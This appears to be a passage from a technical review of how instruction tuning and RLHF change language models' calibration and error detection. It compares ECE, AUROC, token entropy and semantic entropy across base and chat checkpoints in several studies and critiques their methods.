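In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. RLHF generally worsened both the calibration error and the measure that they call "AUC". In their detailed tests of the chat model, they used 1,000 questions from each of the first two datasets and all 817 from TruthfulQA, and estimated confidence from ten sampled answers:

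| Dataset | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | "AUC" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.865 |
| SciQ | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.707 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.407 |

This "AUC" is the average accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, most confident first. If a share $a$ of all answers is right and the order is random, the expected area is simply $a$. If the order is perfect, accuracy stays at 1 until the right answers run out and then falls as $a/c$, where $c$ is the share of answers included, so the area is

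$$a+\int_a^1\frac{a}{c}\,dc=a(1-\ln a)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and ranks its answers at random therefore has an area of 0.80. The area is only slightly higher, at 0.85, for a model that ranks perfectly but is right half the time. The chat model's 0.865 on TriviaQA is consistent with 53% accuracy and a perfect ranking, 86.5% accuracy and a random ranking, or an accuracy between those two with a ranking that is better than random but imperfect. Because the tables do not list accuracy, a fall in this area after RLHF could mean a worse ranking, lower accuracy or both.

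Temperature scaling helped the chat model less than it had helped Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models. This may be partly because the chat model's probabilities were estimated from only ten samples. If all ten samples give the same answer, the estimated probability is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so no temperature can lower it. Those answers also tie in the ranking, even if the model's actual probabilities for them range from 0.85 to 0.9999. Someone with access to the token probabilities could still distinguish them.

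### Alignment sometimes lowered the calibration error

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were all multiple-choice: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag, MedMCQA (medical exams), MMLU and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). They gave no worked examples and scored each option in three ways:

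- the sum of the logits for the tokens in the option's text
- the lowest logit among those tokens
- the logit of the option's letter

They added the lowest-logit score because the options often share most of their text. In one MMLU question, the options are four masses that all begin with 2.2 and differ only in the power of ten, so most of the tokens in the sum barely help distinguish the options.

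ECE fell after tuning for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. In these three cases, static calibration error (SCE), which includes the probabilities of the options the model did not choose, rose or barely changed. With the lowest-logit score, SCE fell by 1% to 6% in four cases, which were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on both HellaSwag and PIQA. With the answer letter, SCE rose for every model on every task.

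Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under strict enough conditions. This is fair for SCE and answer letters, but stricter conditions are not necessarily closer to error detection. Like OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4, SCE also counts the options the model rejected, which error detection does not use.

With the answer letter, OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in SCE on every task and Qwen2 72B had the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this order mainly to the data and algorithms that developers used for tuning, which would support the third view. But relative increases also depend on the base model's error. An increase of 0.08 is 400% for a model that starts at 0.02 and only 80% for one that starts at 0.10, so a well-calibrated base model will tend to rank near the top however it was tuned. Oh and Hwang do not report AUROC, so the ranking of answers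 may have got better or worse in any of these pairs.

### A loss of AUROC in Llama 2

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured AUROC, which they call "calibration", for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They asked both models the first 1,000 validation questions of TriviaQA and of Natural Questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers.

Their score does not use token probabilities. They drew twelve answers per question at a temperature of 0.6, represented each answer as a vector so that similar meanings lie close together, and added up the variance over all the dimensions. A small total means that the answers agree, which counts as high confidence. The twelve samples came either from a single wording of the question or from several paraphrases:

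| Dataset | Sampling | Base AUROC | Chat AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | one wording, twelve samples | 0.875 | 0.792 | −0.083 |
| TriviaQA | six wordings, two samples each | 0.881 | 0.836 | −0.045 |
| Natural Questions | one wording, twelve samples | 0.778 | 0.681 | −0.097 |
| Natural Questions | six wordings, two samples each | 0.779 | 0.731 | −0.048 |

With one wording, the base model puts 12.5% of pairs of right and wrong TriviaQA answers in the wrong order, and the chat model 20.8%. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of only about 1 to 2 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence for the first view, at least for this model and this kind of score.

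Paraphrasing recovers about half of the loss. It raises the chat model's AUROC by 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.050 on Natural Questions, while the base model gains less than 0.01 on either. Apparently, the chat model often repeats one answer for a given wording, and rewording the question reveals disagreement that more samples of the original wording would not. Twelve samples from a chat model like this are probably better spread over several paraphrases than drawn from a single wording.

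Cox and colleagues also measured prompt sensitivity as the share of variance between paraphrases. With two wordings and six samples of each, the share on TriviaQA was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. On Natural Questions, it was 32.1% for the chat model and 25.5% for the base model. If the wording had no effect, the share would still be about 16.7%, because averages of six samples differ by chance.

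This ratio is weaker evidence than the AUROC figures. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, so the ratio is exactly 50% when all twelve answers to a question agree. A chat model that repeats itself more often would therefore have a higher average ratio even if the wording had no effect on it. With six wordings and two samples each, a model that ignored the wording would also have a ratio of 50%, so more frequent agreement would not raise its average. In that setup, the chat model exceeds the base model by only 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions.

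The AUROC result is also limited to one 7B model from 2023, and the loss in AUROC might be smaller for token probabilities. If tuning raises the probability of one answer to 0.97 and another to 0.999, twelve samples of each will usually look much the same, but the token probabilities still rank them.

### A contrary claim from 2026

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, report the opposite, that instruction-tuned models have better AUROC overall than their base versions. This is a single observation in an appendix. The paper is about a new form of semantic entropy that uses ideas from quantum physics, which they tested in 116 experiments on eight models.

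The paper gives little evidence for this claim. It has no table of AUROC by model, and its charts for short answers show base and chat models in separate figures. The chat group is Llama 2 7B and 13B. The base group has the same two sizes plus two models with about a billion parameters, Falcon and Llama 3.2. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that small base models had lower AUROC, so an overall average could favour the chat group even if tuning had changed nothing. They also tested two Mistral 7B models, but these are not a matched pair because the base model is version 0.1 and the instruct model is version 0.3.

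Both papers tested Llama 2 7B and its chat version on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with different scores. Cox and colleagues report figures for that pair, with the spread over five runs, so their result should carry more weight until someone publishes matched figures that show the opposite.

### When only the confident errors are left

Even a well-measured fall in AUROC does not prove that tuning damaged the probabilities, because tuning also changes which questions the model gets wrong.

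Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, all with a confidence of 0.9. Of its 40 wrong answers, 20 have a confidence of 0.3 and 20 have 0.9. The right answers have higher confidence than the first 20 errors and the same confidence as the other 20, so AUROC is 0.75. Now suppose tuning corrects only the 20 low-confidence errors and gives the corrected answers a confidence of 0.9. The chat model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, all at 0.9, so its AUROC is 0.5.

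By that measure, the signal is gone. But the chat model makes no confident errors that the base model didn't also make, and a user who accepts every answer above 0.5 now gets 80 right out of 100 (80%), compared with 60 out of 80 (75%) from the base model.

Tuning could also make a model worse at answering questions while making its error detection look better. If tuning instead replaced 20 of the base model's right answers with wrong ones at 0.3, accuracy would fall to 40% and AUROC would rise to 0.83.

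Reports of AUROC should therefore include accuracy and the number of wrong answers per 100 questions that score above a given threshold. In the first example, that number is 20 both before and after tuning at a threshold of 0.5, so tuning added no confident errors. The Llama 2 comparison may have the same problem, because each model's AUROC is computed on its own answers. Part of the drop in AUROC could come from easily detected errors that the chat model no longer makes.

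### Questions the base model does not answer

Base models also often fail to answer in a usable form. Plaut and colleagues dropped them for this reason, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much can go missing. They asked five models 3,972 short-answer questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The prompt told the model to write a guess and the probability that it was correct, and they discarded every reply in which they could not find both. These are the shares they kept:

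| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.1% | 98.8% |

For Llama 3 8B, a direct comparison would compare the base model's AUROC on about 630 questions with the chat model's on all 3,972. Those 630 are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, the base model may follow the format more often on questions that resemble quizzes in its training data, and it may also answer those more accurately. Limiting the chat model to the same 630 means both models are tested on the same questions, but the result then applies only to the kind of question on which the base model follows the format.

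Counting the missing replies as wrong answers with zero confidence would be much worse, because AUROC would then almost entirely reflect the detection of bad formatting. Suppose half of the 630 usable answers are right and the base model ranks them poorly, with an AUROC of 0.6. Adding more than 3,300 "wrong answers" at zero would raise AUROC to about 0.97, since each would score below every right answer.

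The two Qwen base models lose very few questions. Their tokenizers include a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the reply, while those of the other three base models do not. Models like the Qwen pair are more practical for a quick comparison of matched checkpoints. For the others, worked examples in the prompt help, as they did for He and colleagues' base models, but a fair test would then give the chat model the same examples.

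### The text in front of the answer

A token's probability depends on everything before it, so the same answer has a different score after a different prompt. Kim and Kang measured how much this matters by keeping the answers fixed. Each chat model answered every question once. They then put the same answer after several different prompts and read off the probability of its tokens, using the per-token mean. Since neither the answers nor their grades changed, any change in AUROC had to come from the scores. These are averages over five chat models and four datasets:

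| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

When the full prompt replaces the bare question, the average answer goes from looking very doubtful to fairly certain, and a ranking that was barely better than chance becomes useful. AUROC was higher with the full prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.189, about twice the loss that Cox and colleagues found after tuning.

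Most of the improvement comes from the instruction to be brief, probably because a chat model without it tends to begin with a full sentence. A bare "Paris" is then improbable whether or not it is right, and the score mostly reflects the model's usual phrasing. The position of the word "Answer:" hardly matters, and removing the request for a probability from the full prompt changes AUROC by only 0.002.

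The base versions of the same five models responded differently. Changing from the bare question to the full prompt moved their AUROC by 0.137 on average, but raised it in only nine of the 20 combinations. The choice of prompt is therefore a serious problem when comparing checkpoints, because it can change the apparent effect of tuning. Suppose a base model has an AUROC of 0.70 under both prompts and its chat version matches the average in the table. Tuning then appears to lower AUROC by 0.13 with the bare question and raise it by 0.06 with the full prompt.

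Using the same prompt for both checkpoints does not solve this, because a bare question is a natural input for a base model but an odd one for a chat model, and the reverse is true of a chat template. Kim and Kang argue that no prompt is neutral and that the choice should follow the intended use. If a model scores its own answer, the prompt that produced the answer makes the most sense. When they repeated the test with answers generated with the short-guess instruction, AUROC was 0.775 when the answers were scored with that instruction, 0.730 with the full prompt and 0.573 with the bare question.

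Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to prompt wording. When the models saw the options and had to reply with a letter, changing the prompt shifted AUROC by 0.043 on average. The shift was less than 0.05 in every case except Qwen3.5 9B, where it was 0.173 on SciQ and 0.122 on MMLU. In this format, even the simpler prompt tells the model to give only a letter. The letter comparisons by He and colleagues are therefore less likely to depend on wording than free-text comparisons are.

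### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would have both checkpoints score the same answers, including their own. Researchers would collect one answer to each question from the base model and one from the chat model, and grade each answer once. They would then feed every answer to both checkpoints and record the probability each assigns to every token. The base model's trouble with formats doesn't matter during scoring, because it doesn't have to write anything.

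This gives four AUROCs. In the earlier example, tuning corrected 20 low-confidence errors. Suppose that the chat model gives the 20 discarded wrong answers a probability of 0.05, and that the base model gives 0.2 to the right answers that replaced them:

| | The base model's answers | The chat model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the base model | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Scored by the chat model | 0.75 | 0.50 |

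Switching from the base model to the chat model means moving from the top left to the bottom right, and AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Within each column, where the answers are the same, the chat model's AUROC is at least as high as the base model's. The whole fall therefore comes from the change in answers, not from damage to the scores.

The left column may favor the chat model and the right column the base model. A model usually gives the answers it generated a fairly high probability, even when they are wrong. Another model may give some of them a low probability, and this disagreement is a useful sign of error. Adding a third column, with answers from an unrelated model, would help because neither checkpoint generated them.

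Researchers should test both checkpoints with several prompts, including at least a plain prompt with worked examples and the chat template with a request for a short answer. Reporting every combination is safer than picking one. If researchers want to use each model's best prompt, they should choose it using questions that are not in the comparison. For multiple-choice tasks, recording the total probability on the permitted letters is useful because a base model may put most of its probability elsewhere.

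The score and the grade must belong to the same answer. Kim and Kang found that using the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer raised average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 with the full prompt and from 0.568 to 0.617 with the bare question. Having both checkpoints score the same reference answer would therefore overstate how well likelihood detects errors in real use, where there is no reference answer.

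Researchers can check whether a difference in AUROC is more than noise by resampling the questions with replacement, computing both checkpoints' AUROCs on the same sample, and repeating this thousands of times. Kim and Kang used 10,000 resamples for their comparisons. Because both checkpoints are scored on the same sample, unusually hard questions affect both, and the difference between their AUROCs varies less than either AUROC does.

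The best models to test would be those with a checkpoint released after each stage of tuning. Comparing Mistral 7B with the SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr, for example, would show whether any damage to the scores occurs during preference tuning, as the third view predicts. Oh and Hwang used both checkpoints of seven models to score the same multiple-choice answers. If they kept the individual scores, computing AUROC for those questions would not require running the models again.

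## Free-text answers: token entropy and sampled variety

A single-letter answer leaves little room for style, but in free text, tuning changes the phrasing and length of an answer as well as its content, and all three affect the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives two cities equal probability, so the token naming the city has an entropy of 0.69, while every other token has an entropy of 0.02. The mean token entropy of a three-token answer is then 0.24. If the model names the city in a polite fifteen-token sentence, the mean falls to 0.065, although the model is just as unsure about the city.

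Token entropy measures uncertainty within one answer, whereas semantic entropy and similar scores measure it across several samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small Qwen2.5 chat model to show how each can mislead. On a mathematics question, the samples gave the same wrong answer, so comparing them revealed no uncertainty. On an opinion question, the model spread its token probabilities over many phrasings of a single stance, so token entropy was high even though the model had little uncertainty about the stance itself.

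If tuning reduces the variety among samples more than it reduces token entropy, users of chat models may do better with token entropy.

### Fewer plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far tuning narrows a model's options. Their "branching factor" is

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole answer and $N$ is its length in tokens. $B$ is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A value of 2 is like a coin toss at every token, and a value of 1 means that the model has no real choice.

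Chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions on tasks that included MMLU, news articles and short stories. At the start of an answer, the gap could be tenfold, for example 1.2 for a chat model and 12 for its base model.

Base and chat models also have fewer likely next tokens to choose from as a text goes on, even when they continue a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again. Longer answers therefore tend to have a lower mean token entropy whether or not they are more likely to be right, which complicates comparing a base model that gives short answers with a chat model that gives long ones.

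Part of the narrowing seems to come from a few stylistic words. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but let Llama 3 8B Instruct supply a word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped. Even before tuning, the model apparently had few likely continuations after an opening such as "Sure". High probabilities in those continuations may reflect a familiar way of answering more than knowledge of the facts.

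A small change in branching can accompany a large change in the variety of answers. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B's branching factor on science and mathematics questions from MMLU fell from 1.31 to 1.28 after tuning, at a temperature of 0.6, but the standard deviation of accuracy for single sampled answers fell from 27.8 to 16.4 percentage points. This fits the idea that tuning affects whole sampled answers more than individual tokens, but they did not test whether either measure can be used to identify wrong answers.

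### Ten samples with one meaning

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested both signals as error detectors on 790 questions from TruthfulQA. Liu drew ten samples per question from the chat version of Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 1 and stopped each answer at 40 tokens. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one group. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on those questions, while the token entropy of the model's most probable answer had an AUROC of 0.603.

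The AUROC of 0.500 follows from the definition of entropy. When every sample is in the same group, that group has probability 1 and the entropy is $-1\cdot\log 1=0$. Every question in this subset therefore has an entropy of zero, so right and wrong answers always tie and the AUROC is 0.5. A base model would also have an AUROC of 0.5 on questions where its samples all agree.

Drawing more samples helps only if one of them differs from the others. The single-cluster rate was 46.3% with three samples, 41.9% with five and 40.0% with both seven and ten. Raising the temperature also had a limited effect. In a smaller test with five samples for each of 50 questions, the rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

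But a model that knows an answer should repeat it, so agreement is not always a fault. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model said in all ten samples that they pass harmlessly through the body. Semantic entropy also still ranks the questions with full agreement above the others, which helps if the model gets more of them right. If accuracy were the same in both groups, only 16% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer would tie, because both answers would have to come from the 40% with full agreement.

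Over all 790 questions, the gap between the methods was modest:

| Score | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Token entropy, one answer | 0.599 |
| Similarity between the main answer and five samples | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples grouped by spelling | 0.548 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples grouped by embeddings | 0.542 |

Token entropy was significantly better than both versions of semantic entropy, but not significantly better than the similarity score (p = 0.65), which also depends on samples. Liu advises against relying on sampling when the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. Qwen3-14B's rate was far above that limit, yet the similarity score still did about as well as token entropy. The best reason to use token entropy here is that it needs only one answer.

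### Deciding which samples agree

The 40% depends heavily on how Liu grouped the samples. The main method compares the spelling of two answers by dividing the number of adjacent-character pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs that appear in either answer. Two answers go into the same group if the result is at least 0.4, or if a third answer resembles both.

This method can merge answers that contradict each other. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" have an overlap of about 0.7, so they would be treated as having the same meaning. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore hide the disagreement used to detect errors.

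Liu also tried embeddings, which represent the meaning of each answer as a vector, and entailment models, which group two answers if each implies the other. The results for the same chat model differ enormously:

| Chat model | Grouping method | Questions | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | spelling | 790 | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | embeddings | 790 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | spelling | 200 | 28.5% |
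| Qwen3-14B | entailment, three models | 200 | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | spelling | 200 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | embeddings, two models | 50 | 78% and 92% |

Liu argues that grouping answers by entailment splits them too finely, because two answers that make the same point with different details do not strictly imply each other. This is plausible, and semantic entropy with entailment had an AUROC of only about 0.51 for Qwen3-14B. Sampling can evidently work for some chat models on these questions, though. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, with answers of up to 200 tokens, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.639 when answers were grouped by entailment and 0.625 when they were grouped by spelling.

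Mistral-7B-Instruct had a high single-cluster rate with both embedding models, which Liu treats as independent confirmation. But the two models' cluster counts per question had a correlation of only 0.03. Error detection depends on which questions have more varied answers, and the two sets of counts barely agreed on that. The correlation may be low partly because most questions had just one cluster.

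In the main text, the rate rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold for spelling increases from 0.3 to 0.5, but in the appendix it falls from 59% at 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. Only a fall is consistent with the stated method, because a stricter threshold cannot merge more answers.

The 40-token limit also affects the single-cluster rate. On 50 questions, the rate for Qwen3-14B was 32% with that limit, 10% with a limit of 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Longer texts differ more in spelling even when they mean the same thing, so the drop overstates the gain in real variety. Still, a rate measured on truncated answers is a poor estimate of the rate for a chat model that can finish its sentences.

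Liu ran the models at 4-bit precision, which compresses their weights, and checked the effect with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 30 questions. At a spelling threshold of 0.7, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions both had a single-cluster rate of 6.7%. At 0.6, the rate was 63.3% for the 4-bit version and 26.7% for the 8-bit version. Compression may matter, but 30 questions are too few to tell. The 63.3% is hard to reconcile with the 1.0% in the table, where the threshold was looser, unless some other setting differed.

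### Variety by training stage

Tuning clearly reduced variety in Qwen3-14B. On the first 200 TruthfulQA questions, the single-cluster rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the chat model. Liu used the same grouping and the same compression for both, so neither can easily explain a gap this large. To find the stage responsible, Liu also tested two series of models with intermediate checkpoints:

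| Checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

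Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr series, the rates of 1.5% and 4.0% are three and eight questions out of 200, and SFT and DPO reduced the mean number of groups by about the same amount. In the Tulu 3 series, only one question collapsed, and variety rose after DPO and RLVR. Qwen3-14B lost by far the most variety, but its developers have not released an SFT checkpoint, so nobody can tell from these data which stage caused the loss.

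Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing and also found that no one training stage consistently lowered it most. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13B version DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another series of released checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved more variety. The amount of narrowing seems to depend on the whole training process, including the data, and developers can also train for diversity directly.

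Liu also measured token entropy in the Zephyr series. It averaged 1.175 for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, a total fall of 34%. Semantic entropy fell by only 13%, from 2.170 for the base model to 1.897 for Zephyr, so the variety of answers did not collapse in this series. Liu's explanation for why token entropy still works is that DPO keeps 66% of it while variety collapses. These figures do not support the claim that DPO spares token entropy, though the comparison is imperfect. Ten samples cannot have a semantic entropy above 2.30, so the base model may have had more variety than the measure could register.

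None of these experiments shows that tuning made errors harder to detect. Liu found less variety after tuning but reports no AUROC for any base model, so the study doesn't show whether discrimination also fell. The base models may not have been good detectors either. Qwen3-14B's base version averaged more than nine groups in ten samples. If nearly every question produces nine or ten different answers, the number of groups is as poor a guide to correctness as it is when every question produces one.

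### Mathematical errors and factual errors

Token entropy seems to detect errors much better on mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B was right 84.4% of the time, and the highest token entropy in an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy to 93.2%.

However, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.849 for detecting errors in GSM8K solutions. Wrong solutions tended to be longer, probably because harder problems need more steps and offer more chances to go wrong. Keeping the shorter half of the answers raised accuracy to 96.0%. Adding entropy to length improved AUROC by only 0.002, so a user could look for errors in these solutions by counting tokens and ignoring the probabilities.

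Entropy is weak on TruthfulQA. In a test on 200 of its questions, adding entropy did not significantly improve a model that already included length (p = 0.38). This weakens Liu's argument that entropy has the advantage of working across tasks, which Liu bases on length being close to useless on TruthfulQA.

The result on TruthfulQA also depends on how the answers are graded. In an initial analysis, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.520. In a later comparison of graders, its AUROC was 0.571 when Liu graded by word overlap with reference answers and 0.599 when Llama 3.2 3B was the judge. Word overlap marked 25.9% of the model's answers correct, while the Llama judge marked 54.6% correct. On 175 answers with a clear reference label, the Llama judge matched the label 77% of the time.

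Grading errors of this size can easily change which method looks best. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on 455 TriviaQA questions with manual grading and finds that labelling errors greatly affect how systems rank. The 0.05 gap between token entropy and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA is small compared with the uncertainty about the labels.

Liu also reports that entropy detects errors in half of the 24 question categories, with an AUROC of 0.658. In the other half, the AUROC is 0.395 because wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones, as one would expect where the model confidently repeats misconceptions. But these categories had only about 14 graded questions each. Even if entropy carried no information, splitting categories of that size by whether their AUROC was above or below 0.5 would give averages of roughly 0.63 and 0.37. Liu used cross-validation to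 limit this problem, but the direction of the relationship in a category was consistent across three models only 42.9% of the time, so much of the pattern may be noise.

Calibration was easier to fix. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to labelled answers, reduced ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. A rising curve leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the scaling did little to help find errors.

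TruthfulQA is hard for other methods as well. Tian and colleagues' chat model also did far worse on it than on TriviaQA. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) proposes an uncertainty estimate that had an average AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA across four models. On TriviaQA, the best method was to ask the model whether its answer was true and use the probability of "True", which gave an AUROC of 0.69. The same method scored only 0.427 on TruthfulQA in Liu's test, which is worse than guessing. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to provoke misconceptions, so results on them are a weak guide to ordinary factual questions.

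### Sequence probability before and after tuning

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) provides the comparison that Liu's study lacks. It reports AUROC for base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which uses a different architecture. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. Each model answered once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence, choosing the most probable token at each step.

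Their preferred score is the sequence probability of that answer, without any correction for length. They compared it with several scores from ten samples. One of these, discrete semantic entropy, uses only the share of samples in each group and ignores token probabilities, so it is the kind of score that should suffer most if samples stop varying. These are averages over the three datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

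| Model | Answer | Sequence probability, base | Sequence probability, tuned | Sampled groups, base | Sampled groups, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | phrase | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | phrase | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | phrase | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sentence | 0.649 | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | sentence | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
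| Falcon Mamba 7B | sentence | 0.612 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

For short phrases, tuning lowered the AUROC of sequence probability by at most 0.024, which is within the margin of error. This supports the view that tuning changes the scale of the probabilities but mostly keeps their ranking. Aichberger and colleagues also graded the same phrases by word overlap with the reference answers, which had a larger effect than tuning. AUROC was about 0.1 higher for every model under this grading, and tuning slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 8B.

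For all the models, tuned or not, the AUROC of sequence probability was between 0.07 and 0.14 lower on full sentences than on phrases. The only large drop after tuning was also on full sentences, in Llama 3.1 70B, where AUROC fell from 0.649 to 0.562, several times the standard error. The tuned model put 44% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, compared with 35% before tuning. AUROC fell by 0.034 in the 8B model and did not fall in Falcon Mamba.

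Tuning changed the AUROC of the sampled groups by less than 0.03 in every pair and raised it slightly for sentences, so these results do not show the damage that Liu's argument predicts. For the tuned 70B model, sampled groups ranked sentences better than sequence probability did. This departure from Liu's prediction may be due to sampling temperature, which Aichberger and colleagues chose for each dataset from 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, using questions outside the test set, whereas Liu mostly used 1.0. TruthfulQA may also produce more confident agreement on wrong answers than these datasets do.

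These averages give SVAMP, which has only about 300 questions, the same weight as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which have more than 3,000 each. Each model also scored its own answers, so part of any change in AUROC may come from changes in which questions it got wrong. And because sequence probability falls with every extra token, the loss in the 70B model could reflect sentences that vary more in length or wording after tuning, rather than less information about the facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring only the tokens that state the answer, such as the name of a city.

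## What repair methods recover

Repair methods are another way to test the three views. If tuning has changed only the scale of a chat model's confidence, applying one formula to every score should give an error signal as good as the base model's, but no such formula will help if tuning has also made the model's confidence rank answers in the wrong order.

### What a successful repair proves

Replacing each confidence $s$ with $f(s)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change, however much ECE improves.

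A large drop in ECE after such a rescaling shows that the scale was wrong before, but it doesn't show how good the ranking is. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, where they trained the chat version of Tulu 3 8B only to reduce its calibration error. ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy on four-option questions fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The highest of four probabilities cannot be below 25%, so for confidence to match accuracy, it must have been close to 25% on nearly every question. Such uniform confidence is useless for finding errors.

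When retraining improves the ranking, it may have recovered what tuning destroyed or taught the model something new. For example, a repair might raise a chat model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80. If the base model also had 0.80, the repair may have recovered what was lost. If the base model had 0.72, tuning did not lower the AUROC, and the new training taught the model something that neither the base model nor the chat model had. Telling these cases apart requires the AUROC of the base, chat and repaired models on the same questions. The main results of the studies below never include all three.

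The information may also still be in the chat model but missing from the score. In Cox and colleagues' comparison, paraphrasing the questions recovered about half of the AUROC that Llama 2 had lost, without any retraining.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Temperature scaling normally requires labelled questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's probabilities instead of labels, since base models are usually well calibrated. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), has four steps:

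1. Give both checkpoints the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and record their probabilities for the options.
2. Discard every question on which their top answers differ.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Apply that temperature to all of the chat model's answers.

The second step matters because disagreements push the temperature too high. Suppose the chat model gives option A a probability of 0.95, while the base model gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match to 0.3 is at an infinite temperature. With more than two options, the best temperature can be finite, for example if the base model's top option is a close second for the chat model, but disagreements still usually raise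 it.

The base model's confidence is also about a different answer. Its 0.7 estimates the probability that B is right, but the user wants to know about A. If the checkpoints disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the chat model 60%, then matching the base model's confidence on every question would leave the chat model's mean confidence 6 percentage points below its accuracy.

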